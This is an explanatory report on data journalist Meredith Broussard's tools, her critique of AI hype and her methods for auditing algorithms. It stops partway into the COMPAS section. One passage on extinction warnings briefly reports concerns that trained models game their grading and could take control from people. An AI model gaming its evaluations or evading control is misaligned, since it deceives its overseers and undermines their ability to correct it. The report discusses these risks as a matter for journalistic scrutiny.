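# Meredith Broussard on how journalists cover AI and investigate algorithms

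## Broussard's path from software to data journalism

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist and a professor at New York University's journalism institute. She writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers and has built AI software for her own reporting. MIT Press published her two best-known books. *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) is a plain-language guide to how computers work and where they fail. *More than a Glitch* (2023) argues that racial, gender and disability bias in software comes from how people design the systems, and that calling it a glitch makes it too easy to dismiss.

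Broussard came to journalism from the technology industry. NYU's profile page, *Meredith Broussard*, lists jobs as a software developer at AT&T Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab, and later as features editor at The Philadelphia Inquirer. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, Broussard (2025) recalls studying computer science and English literature, working on 1990s-era AI for the telecom industry, and quitting after a few years to write features. In 2013 she won one of the first full-time tenure-track posts specifically for data journalism. She was teaching at Temple University the following year and at NYU by 2016. When an older professor at her first interview for the 2013 job asked why she had no PhD, she replied that nobody offered one in her field because there were no professors to teach it. She earned a PhD from the University of Westminster in 2025 for her two books and a commentary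 on them.

Broussard defines data journalism as finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories. Reporters already did much of this under the name computer-assisted reporting, which meant working through records with spreadsheets and databases. The newer name, which she first noticed around 2011, also covered work that web browsers had since made possible, such as interactive charts. Bhargava (2026) remarked in *Learn CARefully*, a keynote to German science and data journalists, that the older name now sounds dated. It is still part of the initials of NICAR, the main American conference in the field.

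Much of her work concerns algorithms. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the procedure a bank's software uses to approve or reject an applicant based on income and debts. Reporters are interested in algorithms like the bank's, which make decisions about people.

Broussard's best-known idea is technochauvinism, her word for the assumption that technological solutions are superior to others. She argues instead for using the correct tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer. In a 2018 interview with the Los Angeles Times, *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, she said a board book works very well for a small child learning to read, since it needs no mouse and never runs out of power. She contrasted this with One Laptop per Child, a programme to give schoolchildren cheap laptops.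 Its planners, she said, had not thought through electricity at home, lesson plans in local languages or who would fix a broken machine in the middle of class. She also called herself pro-technology, in schools and generally. The rule is hard to dispute, but applying it requires finding out what works in each case. Broussard's own first attempt to do that used a lot of software.

Broussard describes her work as reporting "with and about" AI. Reporting with AI, which she did first, means using software to find or analyse a story on any subject. Reporting about AI covers the technology itself or the companies selling it, and includes algorithmic accountability reporting, which investigates how algorithms exercise power over people. *AI applications in investigative journalism*, a 2026 Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) review of 44 studies, makes the same distinction, treating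 AI both as a reporter's tool and as something for reporters to scrutinise.

### Stacked Up and the missing textbooks

When Broussard's son was in first grade, he had to write down natural resources for homework. She suggested oil, gas and coal, and he told her those were wrong because they weren't on the teacher's list. The homework led to a project that Broussard (2014) describes in "Why Poor Schools Can't Win at Standardized Testing", an article for The Atlantic. She and a team of developers set out to beat the third-grade state test, the Pennsylvania System of School Assessment, by computer. After six months she concluded that the way to beat it was to read the textbook.

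One question from the 2009 test shows what she meant. Third-graders had to write a three-digit even number and explain how they got it. A child who gave a correct number but a loose explanation got one point out of two. The graders wanted an explanation that Everyday Math, the curriculum in most of the city's elementary schools, drills in detail. A child without the book can still learn what an even number is, but will struggle to guess how the test-maker wants the reasoning worded.

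So Broussard asked whether Philadelphia's public schools had the books their pupils needed for the state tests and, if not, what it would cost to supply them.

Answering the question took more data than she expected. She told Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, for its 2015 article *Putting the Data Science Into Journalism*, that a lone reporter can generally analyse one data set and a small team two or three, but that she needed at least 15 and no existing software would do the calculation. The first obstacle was that the district had no list of which curriculum each school used. It did have a central inventory, the Textbook Storage System, where schools were supposed to record their books, so Broussard used the titles in it to work out the curriculum. Her program, Stacked Up, then checked whether each school had as many copies of a required book as pupils who needed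 it. If there were too few, the program multiplied the shortfall by the book's price.

In 2012–13, Tilden Middle School had 117 eighth-graders and, according to the inventory, 42 copies of their reading textbook, *Elements of Literature*, which left 75 pupils without one. At $114.75 each, 75 more copies would have cost $8,606.25, the figure given in The Philadelphia Citizen's *The Mystery of the Missing Textbooks*. The school's book allowance that year was $30.30 per pupil for all subjects.

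Broussard calculated that schools across the city had, on average, 27 percent of the books that the recommended curriculum called for. At least ten schools had none, according to their own records. She estimated that buying the missing books would cost $68 million, but the district had cut its textbook budget to zero.

Those numbers are only as reliable as the inventory, which was bad, as Broussard says in the article. At the Academy at Palumbo, a selective high school, the printout listed zero copies of a calculus book. She and a maths teacher looked in the department's book closet and found 24 new copies in a box on the floor. A calculus teacher down the hall was using a different book, salvaged from a closed school, which wasn't on Broussard's sheet either. The district's spokesman, Fernando Gallard, told The Philadelphia Citizen that the district did not use the database; principals counted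 their own books and sent in a list. The 27 percent figure therefore measures what the database recorded, which could differ from what was on the shelves. Broussard thought her cost estimate was more likely too low than too high, but unrecorded books like those at Palumbo would have pushed it up, and one school visit can't show which kind of error was more common.

Others soon found support for the part of her story about record-keeping. In March 2015, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In cash strapped Philly school district a hidden treasure trove of books* described thousands of usable books from closed schools sitting unsorted in the basement of the district's headquarters. The Pennsylvania Auditor General's *Performance Audit* later faulted the district for failing to account properly for textbooks after it closed 23 school buildings in June 2013, and for leaving the books idle in storage.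 The district still had record-keeping problems in 2026, when The Philadelphia Citizen described a City Controller's report from that February in which more than 60 percent of the district assets tested were wrongly recorded or impossible to find.

The shortage remained in dispute. Gallard told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Warehoused books spur a world of comment* (2015), that he had looked into such complaints for years and found them mostly untrue or easily fixed. The president of the teachers' union asked in reply whether teachers were imagining that they lacked books. Gallard also said passing on the books from one closed high school had saved more than $2 million. If that is right, the district could have met some of Broussard's $68 million by moving books it already owned.

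The day after the Atlantic article appeared, Ladner (2014) disputed its explanation in *The Atlantic Article that Should Have Been Called “Why Poor Students Should…”*. He wrote that the district spent about $20,000 per pupil each year, so it had the money for books and chose to spend it on other things. By his figure, Tilden's $30.30 was about 0.15 percent of spending per pupil. That looks more like a matter of priorities than Broussard's account of a district too poor to buy books, but it doesn't contradict her description of the classrooms.

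Her claim about test scores is the weakest of the three. Tilden's eighth-graders averaged 29.4 percent in reading against 57.9 percent for the district, but low scores at one badly stocked school don't show how much was due to the books rather than to poverty or to pupils changing schools mid-year, which Broussard reports was common. Pennsylvania's tests were also less closely tied to the textbooks than her argument suggests. The firm that graded the state's tests was a partner of McGraw-Hill in a federal testing contract, but Tilden's reading book came from Houghton Mifflin. Broussard herself told The Philadelphia Citizen that books alone would not magically raise scores.

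### The Story Discovery Engine

While working on the schools, Broussard realised that other education reporters could use the same program. She called the general design a Story Discovery Engine and explained it in *Artificial intelligence tool for reporters*, Broussard (2014). She writes that an investigative story often starts when a reporter notices a conflict between what is and what should be. In public affairs, what should be is usually already written in a law or policy. A programmer can turn that text into logical rules, apply them to real-world data, and flag where the data don't match the rules.

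This is an old kind of AI called an expert system, which applies hand-written rules to facts. In machine learning, which later took over the field, the program derives its own patterns from examples. Expert systems date from the 1970s, when computer scientists hoped to write out what a doctor or a lawyer knows as rules and build a program that could answer anyone's questions. They gave up after some years because human knowledge turned out to be too complicated to capture this way.

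Broussard kept the rules but left the conclusion to the reporter. A Story Discovery Engine produces a page of charts about one school. The reporter looks for something odd, considers it in light of her own knowledge of the beat, and goes out to check. Checking mattered at Palumbo, where the printout wrongly showed zero calculus books. A program that published conclusions directly from the data would have reported that false figure. But the zero was an excellent lead, because it took Broussard to a locked office where she could see that the district didn't know what it owned.

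She also hoped the design would save money, since a newsroom could build one engine for a beat and get dozens of stories from it. Broussard (2015) judged the approach a valid option for newsrooms in her journal paper on the prototype, *Artificial Intelligence for Investigative Reporting*. Stray (2019) was less hopeful in a later survey of the field, *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism*, arguing that journalism problems are often unique to a single story, which makes it hard to spread the cost of a complex model over several projects. Stray was thinking partly of systems that need training data, which a rule-based engine doesn't, but the concern about cost applies to both. Philadelphia's school officials showed little interest in adopting Stacked Up. Some University of Pennsylvania students who had read about it in her book later tried to turn the technology into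 a product for school districts.

### Bailiwick

The real test of the idea was Bailiwick, a second engine that Broussard built for a different beat, to find stories in campaign-finance data. She had a fellowship from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, and the tool took a year to plan and build. She first interviewed leading campaign-finance reporters about how they worked and which kinds of story they wrote most often, then designed the system to bring up the data those stories needed. Reporters usually mine one data set at a time, but Bailiwick joined several, so a user could look up a candidate and see which outside groups were spending for or against that person, and how much.

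In October 2016 she described the result, Bailiwick, to her NYU colleague Joshua Tucker for *Here's a new tool that allows journalists to quickly and easy visualize*, Tucker (2016). The tool covered more than 4,000 federal candidates and 17,000 political committees. She pointed out that Donald Trump's campaign had spent $1.9 million on hats, up from $1.5 million in August, and said she would love somebody to write about it. The founder of the travel site Skift had already opened Bailiwick on his laptop while Broussard presented it at a conference at Stanford, found several ideas and assigned one on the spot. The article reported that Trump had spent more than $5.9 million on flights with his own private jet service. Twenty-five of Broussard's students were also using the tool. This is decent evidence that the design worked on a second subject, but one commissioned article and a class are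 weak evidence that busy newsrooms would have taken it up.

They had only until mid-2017 to try, when the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data feed and Broussard shut Bailiwick down. The database held 94.2 million records by 1 January 2017. Bailiwick collected updates from the commission's website every night and reloaded all of the commission's data once a week, so it depended on the format staying the same. Producing many stories from one engine therefore has a running cost that the original promise left out, because someone has to repair a live tool whenever its source changes, while a newspaper article from 2016 stays readable without further work.

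For years, people hearing about the Story Discovery Engine asked Broussard whether it was a machine that produced story ideas, and she always said no. In 2015 she told Communications of the ACM that no such machine existed and that nobody would want one, because computers weren't creative enough. People kept asking, and eventually she wondered whether she could build it. She and her collaborators made a working prototype, which she told Tucker she hoped to finish before the 2018 election, but the feature never got past a proof of concept.

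Her tools also caused a more basic confusion, because people who heard "artificial intelligence" thought of Commander Data from *Star Trek* or HAL 9000 from *2001*, while Broussard was talking about database rules for counting textbooks. She writes in her thesis that, in the classroom and the newsroom, she often had to explain what AI is and is not before she could explain how she had reached a conclusion in her reporting. *Artificial Unintelligence* grew out of those explanations. In its introduction, she distinguishes general AI, a machine with intelligence across all or most tasks, from narrow AI, a system built for particular tasks, and says that only narrow AI exists. The book has a chapter each on Stacked Up and Bailiwick.

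## The case against hype in AI coverage, and how well it holds

Broussard's objection to hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them, came out of the same years of explaining. In 2018 she told New Humanist, a British magazine, that she had realised one day that she'd been hearing the same promises about technology for decades, and that very few had come true. She makes her case in pieces, across two books and many interviews. This report arranges them as an argument in four steps, but the order is not hers.

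The case against hype starts with companies' financial interest in raising customers' expectations. In *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, a 2023 interview for the technology news site The Markup, Broussard told Vo that many people who make technology like to portray it as mysterious and powerful, partly to get others to spend more on it.

Reporters then pass the claims on. Broussard complained to Vo about a New York Times article that made AI cancer detection sound imminent, although such software had existed since the 1990s. She writes in her thesis that most technology writing takes its examples from science fiction. In *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, a review of her first book, Heath (2021) picks out the related point that people in tech culture share praise for new products and shun critics. A reporter who relies on insiders will therefore hear mostly praise.

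Readers come away with the wrong idea of what AI is. Broussard told New Humanist that "AI" can refer to real computational statistics or to a fictional machine like Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. Programmers use "machine learning" for a specific process, but Heath notes that other people take it to mean something like human learning. Broussard admits that even to her, the phrase suggests a sentient being in the computer.

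Finally, institutions trust systems that don't work as promised. *More Than a Glitch ft. Meredith Broussard*, a 2023 review by Balakrishnan, retells two of her cases. During the pandemic, the International Baccalaureate, which awards a secondary-school diploma, used an algorithm to assign grades based partly on each school's past results, which hurt hard-working students at poorly resourced schools. Chicago's police had software that predicted who would be involved in a shooting, and officers kept visiting Robert McDaniel, who had a relatively clean record. His neighbours grew wary, and someone who suspected he was an informer later shot him.

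Broussard counters hype with plain explanation. She says AI is "just math", and tries to write about the maths slowly and reassuringly because so many people are anxious about it. *Artificial Unintelligence* takes readers through an exercise in predicting which passengers survived the Titanic. In exercises of this kind, the programmer gives the computer details of some passengers, such as sex, age and ticket class, and whether each one lived. The computer finds patterns that link those details to survival, and the programmer tests the patterns on passengers the computer hasn't seen.

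She also deliberately uses domestic examples, which she calls a feminist intervention. To show that every data set contains human mistakes, she describes kindergarteners who tally the pockets in their classroom each week and always get it a bit wrong because they are still learning to count. She advised Vo to "turn down the hype" around promises about the future.

### What studies of the coverage found

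Broussard bases her view of the press on reading it and working in it, while other researchers have measured the coverage. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reviewed their work in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). In 2018 a team at the institute found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The team also thought the coverage encouraged readers to expect a pseudo-general AI that could solve nearly any problem, which is very close to Broussard's complaint. Canadian researchers found few critical voices in the established press, and a review of 30 studies found that most of them judged the coverage largely positive.

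That is good support for her claim about who gets quoted, but weaker evidence of hype, because an article can start from a press release, quote an engineer and still be accurate. Most of the studies also predate the boom in generative AI. Early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they swung between hopes that it would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger, so the older finding that coverage was generally cheerful may not apply to newer coverage.

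Finding hype requires comparing what an article claims with what the product does. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried this in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They analysed more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the problems they found into 18 types. These include putting pictures of robots on stories about ordinary software, treating company staff as neutral sources, and mentioning limitations only at the end.

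They counted 19 problems in a 2019 New York Times feature on Bakpax, an education product. Nearly all the feature's sources were company spokespeople, and it played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. A 2019 CNN story opened with the claim that AI can diagnose disease as well as specialists. The study behind it had found that fewer than 1 percent of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the story called that the real message. A sample of fifty-odd articles from five outlets can illustrate these problems but can't establish how common they are.

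The claim that news coverage leads to bad purchases has the least support. CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a 2023 guide for reporters by Kapoor and two journalists, describes a clear case of misplaced trust. In 2016 Epic, a large American health-software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without independent validation until 2021, when University of Michigan researchers tested it and found that it worked much worse than advertised. But nothing in the case shows that news stories persuaded the hospitals, and there is no such evidence in the cases of the International Baccalaureate and the Chicago police either.

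In the guide, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell says that inaccurate headlines often influence lawmakers. That's plausible, though it is one person's experience. Balakrishnan points to a simpler cause, that automating judgment is very profitable. If so, companies would keep selling bad systems even if every reporter were sceptical.

### General AI and driverless cars

Some of Broussard's own technical claims have held up better than others. In the introduction to her 2018 book, she wrote that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s, and that it is now called "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence". But that term, which the philosopher John Haugeland coined in the 1980s, normally means AI that works by applying explicit rules to symbols, as expert systems do. By that definition, Stacked Up, with its hand-written rules about textbooks, is good old-fashioned AI, even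 though it is very narrow software.

Broussard was half right that people gave up on general AI. Many researchers did turn to particular tasks, but two of the best-known labs, DeepMind (founded in 2010) and OpenAI (2015), were already trying to build general AI when her book came out.

The distinction has also become harder to apply. In 2018 it was easy to call a program that played Go narrow. Today a single language model can write essays, software and mathematical proofs, so it isn't built for particular tasks the way a Go program was, and people disagree about whether it counts as general. Writing that only narrow AI exists corrected a misunderstanding in 2018, but a reporter who writes it in 2026 is taking a side in that disagreement.

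Broussard's doubts about driverless cars began with a 2007 ride that, by her account, almost killed her in a Boeing parking lot. In 2018 she told New Humanist that the technology had improved but not enough for everyday use, which was fair at the time. She went further in an online book chat with Mia Shah-Dand in May 2020, where she listed self-driving cars with flying cars and jet packs and said "they've never worked". She added that the industry had promised to have self-driving cars on the road that year.

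That October, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. It has since begun carrying paying passengers in several other American cities.

One of her arguments against the cars can be checked. She said in 2018 that a driverless car navigates by GPS, so it will crash if a truck with a cheap GPS jammer pulls up beside it at high speed. But Waymo's cars locate themselves largely by comparing sensor readings with a detailed stored map, and they detect other vehicles with cameras, radar and lasers, so losing GPS would not necessarily make them crash.

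Broussard was right that the industry had overpromised. Waymo still operates only in limited areas. But a reporter who had accepted in May 2020 that the self-driving car was a fantasy would have been poorly prepared to cover Waymo's launch five months later.

### Mediocrity and the 722 manuscripts

Broussard's harshest verdict on language models is in the thesis, where she argues that they choose words that are popular rather than good, and so produce "mediocrity, not excellence". In October 2024 she asked NotebookLM, a Google product, to summarise *Artificial Unintelligence* chapter by chapter. In one summary, the children counting pockets became kindergarteners collecting pocket money. She explained that a language model picks the statistically most likely next word, and "pocket money" is a much more common phrase than "pocket data".

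She was writing about prose, and her judgment is reasonable for those summaries, but it is wrong as a general rule about language models. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use proof-checking software, describes language models solving hard problems that humans could not. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are deeply worried about careless use of the technology, but they too write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". A model limited to the most popular next phrase could hardly find a proof that nobody had written before. Calling AI "just math" doesn't help either, because knowing what the system is made of doesn't tell readers what it can do.

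OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how hard these results are to report well. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this checking is exhaustive and goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

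The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Only about 45 percent of the papers came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), though a credulous reporter might have written that AI had solved 372 problems and a computer had checked the proofs. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and had only posted the code that went with each paper.

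Even complete code needs a human reader, because Lean doesn't check whether the statement proved in the code matches the one in the paper. An example from Xena looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, although it would reject any proof of it.

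A reporter who doubts AI by reflex would have made different mistakes. Such a reporter might have written that OpenAI's mathematics had been discredited within a day, when only three of 722 papers (about 0.4 percent) had failed, all because of one error, and none of the three had Lean code. The reporter could also have cited a bug that Lean's developers had found in the software and concluded that computer checking means little. Xena also rejects that conclusion, because the code is important evidence once someone has checked what it states and that it runs. People hadn't yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers, but there was no reason to expect the papers to fail.

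Distrusting OpenAI would not have helped much, since the company had been fairly candid. It had warned that some results without a formal version could have issues and disclosed that the model attempted about 4,000 problems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). If all 372 problems came from that pool, the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of it. That rate is useful to a reader who has only heard "722", and it is still remarkable for unsolved problems.

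Broussard's habit of asking who can check a claim works well here. Mathematicians on an advisory group that OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because they feared it would put the companies too far ahead of everyone else. Outsiders can't rerun the model, although they can read the proofs. Some of the standard warnings about hype work less well. Kapoor and Narayanan advise against comparing AI with human skills because AI tools only work in a narrow range of settings. An editor who applied that rule in October 2026 would have cut the most newsworthy fact in the story, that the model had solved problems people had not.

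The release even partly supports her complaint about prose. OpenAI promised better citations and clearer explanations in future papers, and a human had edited one of the write-ups to make it readable.

### Warnings of extinction

In her thesis, Broussard objects to a NotebookLM summary that described her as hoping for a future in which technology doesn't threaten our lives. She writes that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is not an existential threat but "merely another technology". In support, she quotes her first book, where she says that the process behind song recommendations shouldn't make anyone think machines will rise up and take over the world. She is surely right about song recommendations, but they are weak evidence about systems that can write software and act on their own.

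In 2023 Vo asked Broussard about a one-sentence letter in which 350 leaders in technology and AI warned of human extinction. Broussard replied that the conversation should focus on the harm AI does to real people every day. She mentioned racially biased software for predicting reoffending, soap dispensers that don't respond to dark skin, and a welfare-fraud algorithm in Rotterdam that, she said, had merely picked out recent immigrants. Her argument is about where attention should go, and it leaves open whether the warning is true.

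Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about attention, and it is somewhat persuasive because investigations take months and newsrooms are small. But the research Nielsen reviewed found that industry led the coverage, which was mostly positive. Those studies suggest that product announcements, far more than killer robots, took up the space Broussard wants for present harms.

The opposing case is that a serious warning is news, and reporters should investigate it like any other claim. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI systems could take control away from people. He also worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and that nobody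 knows how to keep it under control.

Broussard's point that mystique sells products is a good reason to be wary when a company's chief executive talks this way. It is a weaker reason to dismiss Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks.

Reporters can't verify a prediction of takeover in advance, but they can investigate the reasons given for it. For example, they can check whether models have already gamed their grading. They can ask the companies how often they catch this, what they do next and whether anyone outside has seen the records. They can also press Christiano on how that behaviour would lead to a takeover. Some of the answers might well make the warning look weaker.

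Broussard's questions about how a system works, who profits from a claim and who has checked it don't depend on her forecasts. They are equally useful whether a reporter expects AI to bring disaster or disappointment. Cutts (2026), in *AI is Changing Science*, similarly advises science reporters to learn the strengths of AI tools as well as their weaknesses.

Broussard's advice to turn down the hype depends on a forecast that AI will fall short of the claims made for it. Decades of broken promises about AI justify asking for evidence before printing the next one. In 2026, a reporter who asked for evidence for the claims about AI in mathematics would have found much of it.

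## How reporters can investigate an algorithm

Often nobody outside the company has tested the software that scores a defendant or a patient, so a reporter who wants evidence has to do the testing. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, coined the term "algorithmic accountability" in a 2013 article for Slate. In *The Algorithms Beat*, he describes this kind of reporting as traditional watchdog journalism applied to algorithms. Most of the stories he has collected concern unfair treatment of a group, a mistaken prediction, a broken law or social norm, or people misusing a tool.

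Broussard joined a field that already had a name and some methods, and she mostly added a way of telling the story. She builds or runs the technology herself and appears in the piece as a character, so that readers learn how the technology works as she does. She calls this immersion reporting for technology. For one chapter of *Artificial Unintelligence*, she joined the Startup Bus, a programming contest held on a cross-country bus trip. She chose it because it seemed the most provocative contest available. She compares some of these projects to the stunts of Nellie Bly, who had herself committed to an asylum in 1887 to report on it.

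### From a broad subject to a narrow question

The thesis gives the fullest account of how Broussard works. She first reads the popular press and scholarly journals to learn what the leading people in a field are working on and which problems they have solved. She then interviews both amateurs and experts, loosely at first and later with prepared questions. She uses this research to choose a very specific question whose answer might add a little to what is known.

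Broussard chooses a method only after that. If the software she needs doesn't exist, she may build a prototype, as she did with Stacked Up. If the story is about someone else's software, she usually reverse engineers it, which means working out how it behaves without the maker's help. She reads the documentation, checks her findings in interviews and repeats the process until she is satisfied. Then she explains the result in plain language and tries to link to the documentation.

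She says little about the technical part, but Diakopoulos covers it in detail in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). A reporter who can vary the inputs to even a secret algorithm and record the outputs can build a theory of how it works. The Wall Street Journal did this when it suspected that online shops were charging people different prices. Its reporters simulated customers in different places, with different browsing histories, and compared the prices each one saw. At Staples, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pricing pattern.

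Broussard typically publishes no code for her reverse-engineering stories, although she argued in a 2016 journal article for sharing code so that others can reproduce the work. Without the code, her results are harder to check, because documentation and interviews help but don't let a critic rerun the test.

In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much* (2023), Broussard said reporters can no longer just say they don't know what problems a system might have. They can guess, and ask whether anyone has evaluated it for gender, ability or racial bias. She also tries to separate what nobody knows from what she personally doesn't know, and dislikes the phrase "black box" because it suggests that nobody can explain the system. This is a good habit, though with today's large language models even the developers often can't say why a model gave a particular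 answer.

Broussard has also worked with ORCAA, a firm that does algorithmic audits, which are structured tests of whether a system is accurate and treats groups fairly. Its auditors often work inside a company with that company's cooperation, but reporters usually have to do external audits, without access to code or trade secrets. She shares the firm's two opening questions in *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, published in Issues in Science and Technology: What would it mean for this algorithm to work? How could it fail, and for whom?

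Broussard brings two assumptions to an audit: that technology discriminates by default and that AI works less well than people imagine. These assumptions help her decide where to look, but they can also lead her to a conclusion too early. In 2021 Sujin Kim, a student applying to graduate schools, couldn't get her exam scores because of a problem with her identity photos. Kim thought her face had been out of frame. Broussard suspected racism in the facial recognition software, and cited a US government study in which such software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black or East Asian faces than white ones.

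That range was for software wrongly matching photos of two different people. If software delayed Kim's scores, it more likely failed to match two photos of the same person, and the study found much smaller racial gaps in that error. Broussard does write that both explanations were plausible, and the evidence didn't support a stronger conclusion.

### Her own mammograms

Doctors found Broussard's breast cancer after a routine mammogram in late 2019, and a note in her medical record said an AI had also read the scan. In Marketplace's *Would you trust a cancer screening by artificial intelligence* (2024), she said she wanted to know whose AI it was, how well it worked and what it had found, but couldn't get answers. So after her treatment she tested a different AI, a breast cancer detection model that Krzysztof Geras, a colleague at NYU, had put online with a 2018 paper.

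In *More than a Glitch*, Broussard recounts testing a cancer-detection model on her own breast scans. She had expected to give it her whole medical record, but it took only two images of each breast. The hospital's download didn't work, so she took screenshots of the scans, and her research assistant, Isaac Robinson, ran them through the model. Surgeons had already removed one of the breasts because of cancer, but the model found no significant sign of cancer in it.

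The problem was that the screenshots were low-resolution, and the model needed high-resolution images. They also looked black and white but were stored as colour images, with three numbers for each pixel instead of the one the model required. Broussard had the imaging company post her a CD, bought a drive to read it, and had Robinson convert the files and try again. This time the model drew a box around the right place and gave it a malignancy score of 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1.

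Broussard wondered whether the score of 0.213 meant a 20 percent chance of cancer. Geras told her it wasn't a percentage and that 0.213 was really high. People have to choose the score at which a scan deserves concern. Geras couldn't remember the threshold for his model, only that it was below 0.2.

Given the right files, the model found a cancer that Broussard's surgeon said was visible to the naked eye. The test can't show how often the model would miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. Measuring that requires many scans from women with and without cancer, because a program that drew a box on every scan could also have passed Broussard's test. She never got to test the hospital's AI, so her result isn't evidence about that system.

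The failed first run is probably the more useful part for other reporters. If she had stopped there, she could have reported that AI missed an obvious cancer when the mistake was her own. Michael Keller, then at The Daily Beast, had a similar problem when he tested which misspelt words the iPhone refused to correct. He first queried the spelling software directly, then noticed that the phone itself corrected some words that had gone uncorrected in his queries. He had to start again with a simulated phone and a script that typed like a person.

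Broussard's experiment could not settle whether such software is useful, and her broader verdict now looks dated. In *Bias in Healthcare AI* (2024), a Breastcancer.org podcast, she told Jamie DePolo that paying an extra $40 for an AI reading wasn't particularly worth it, and that breast cancer doctors had not found this kind of technology hugely useful. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't contradict her 2023 comment to Vo that AI would not replace them any time soon.

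### The kidney formula

Broussard's thesis also mentions a planned article on medical racism, which will discuss audits of the systems used to decide who qualifies for a kidney transplant. Anyone with a calculator can check the best-known problem in this area.

Doctors use a formula called eGFR to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. It uses the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle. A lower score means worse kidney function. The older American formulas also raised the scores of Black patients by 16 or 21 percent, depending on the version, according to DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*. A patient needed a score of 20 or below to start waiting for a transplant.

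The formula with the smaller increase multiplied a Black patient's score by 1.159. A white patient who scored 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which was too high. The Black patient's unadjusted score would have to fall to about 17.3 before the adjusted score reached 20. The wait matters because patients who join the list earlier get higher priority and have a better chance of avoiding dialysis, according to a kidney specialist in UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022).

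The adjustment came from research that found higher creatinine in Black patients and attributed it to greater muscle mass. In *Is the patient Black?*, an investigation published by The Markup, Durham (2025) calls that research superficial and traces how the formula affected patients. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the national waiting list, banned race-based eGFR in July 2022. In January 2023 it told every transplant programme to find the Black patients affected and credit them with the waiting time they had lost. Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student in Philadelphia who had spent four years on dialysis, learned about the adjustment from a letter that March. The credit brought her total waiting time to about eight years, and she had a new kidney by July.

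Two Philadelphia hospitals adjusted the waiting times of 405 patients, and 122 of them have had transplants. Pooja Singh, who runs the kidney division there, told Durham that those patients would have had transplants anyway, but possibly a year or two later.

National figures came out after Durham's article. More than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), a summary of a study of more than 181,000 adults. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. This early increase is modest, and the waiting-time credit could only change people's places in the queue because it didn't add any kidneys.

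The formula was public, so Durham didn't need to reverse engineer it but did have to find people it had delayed. Journalists didn't lead the campaign against the formula. A Boston hospital dropped its race adjustment in 2017, and a 2020 paper by the Harvard professor David Jones and his students prompted others to follow. Durham counted 42 medical risk calculators and five lab test results that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. A common lung test still sets the expected lung capacity for Black patients 10 to 15 percent lower, which can hide disease and make it harder for them to join the lung transplant list. Reporters could usefully investigate these formulas now.

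### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

Broussard traces all the later work on algorithmic accountability in policing to a study of online adverts by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney and to ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. COMPAS is software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Officials use such scores in decisions about bail, probation and parole, and sometimes in sentencing.

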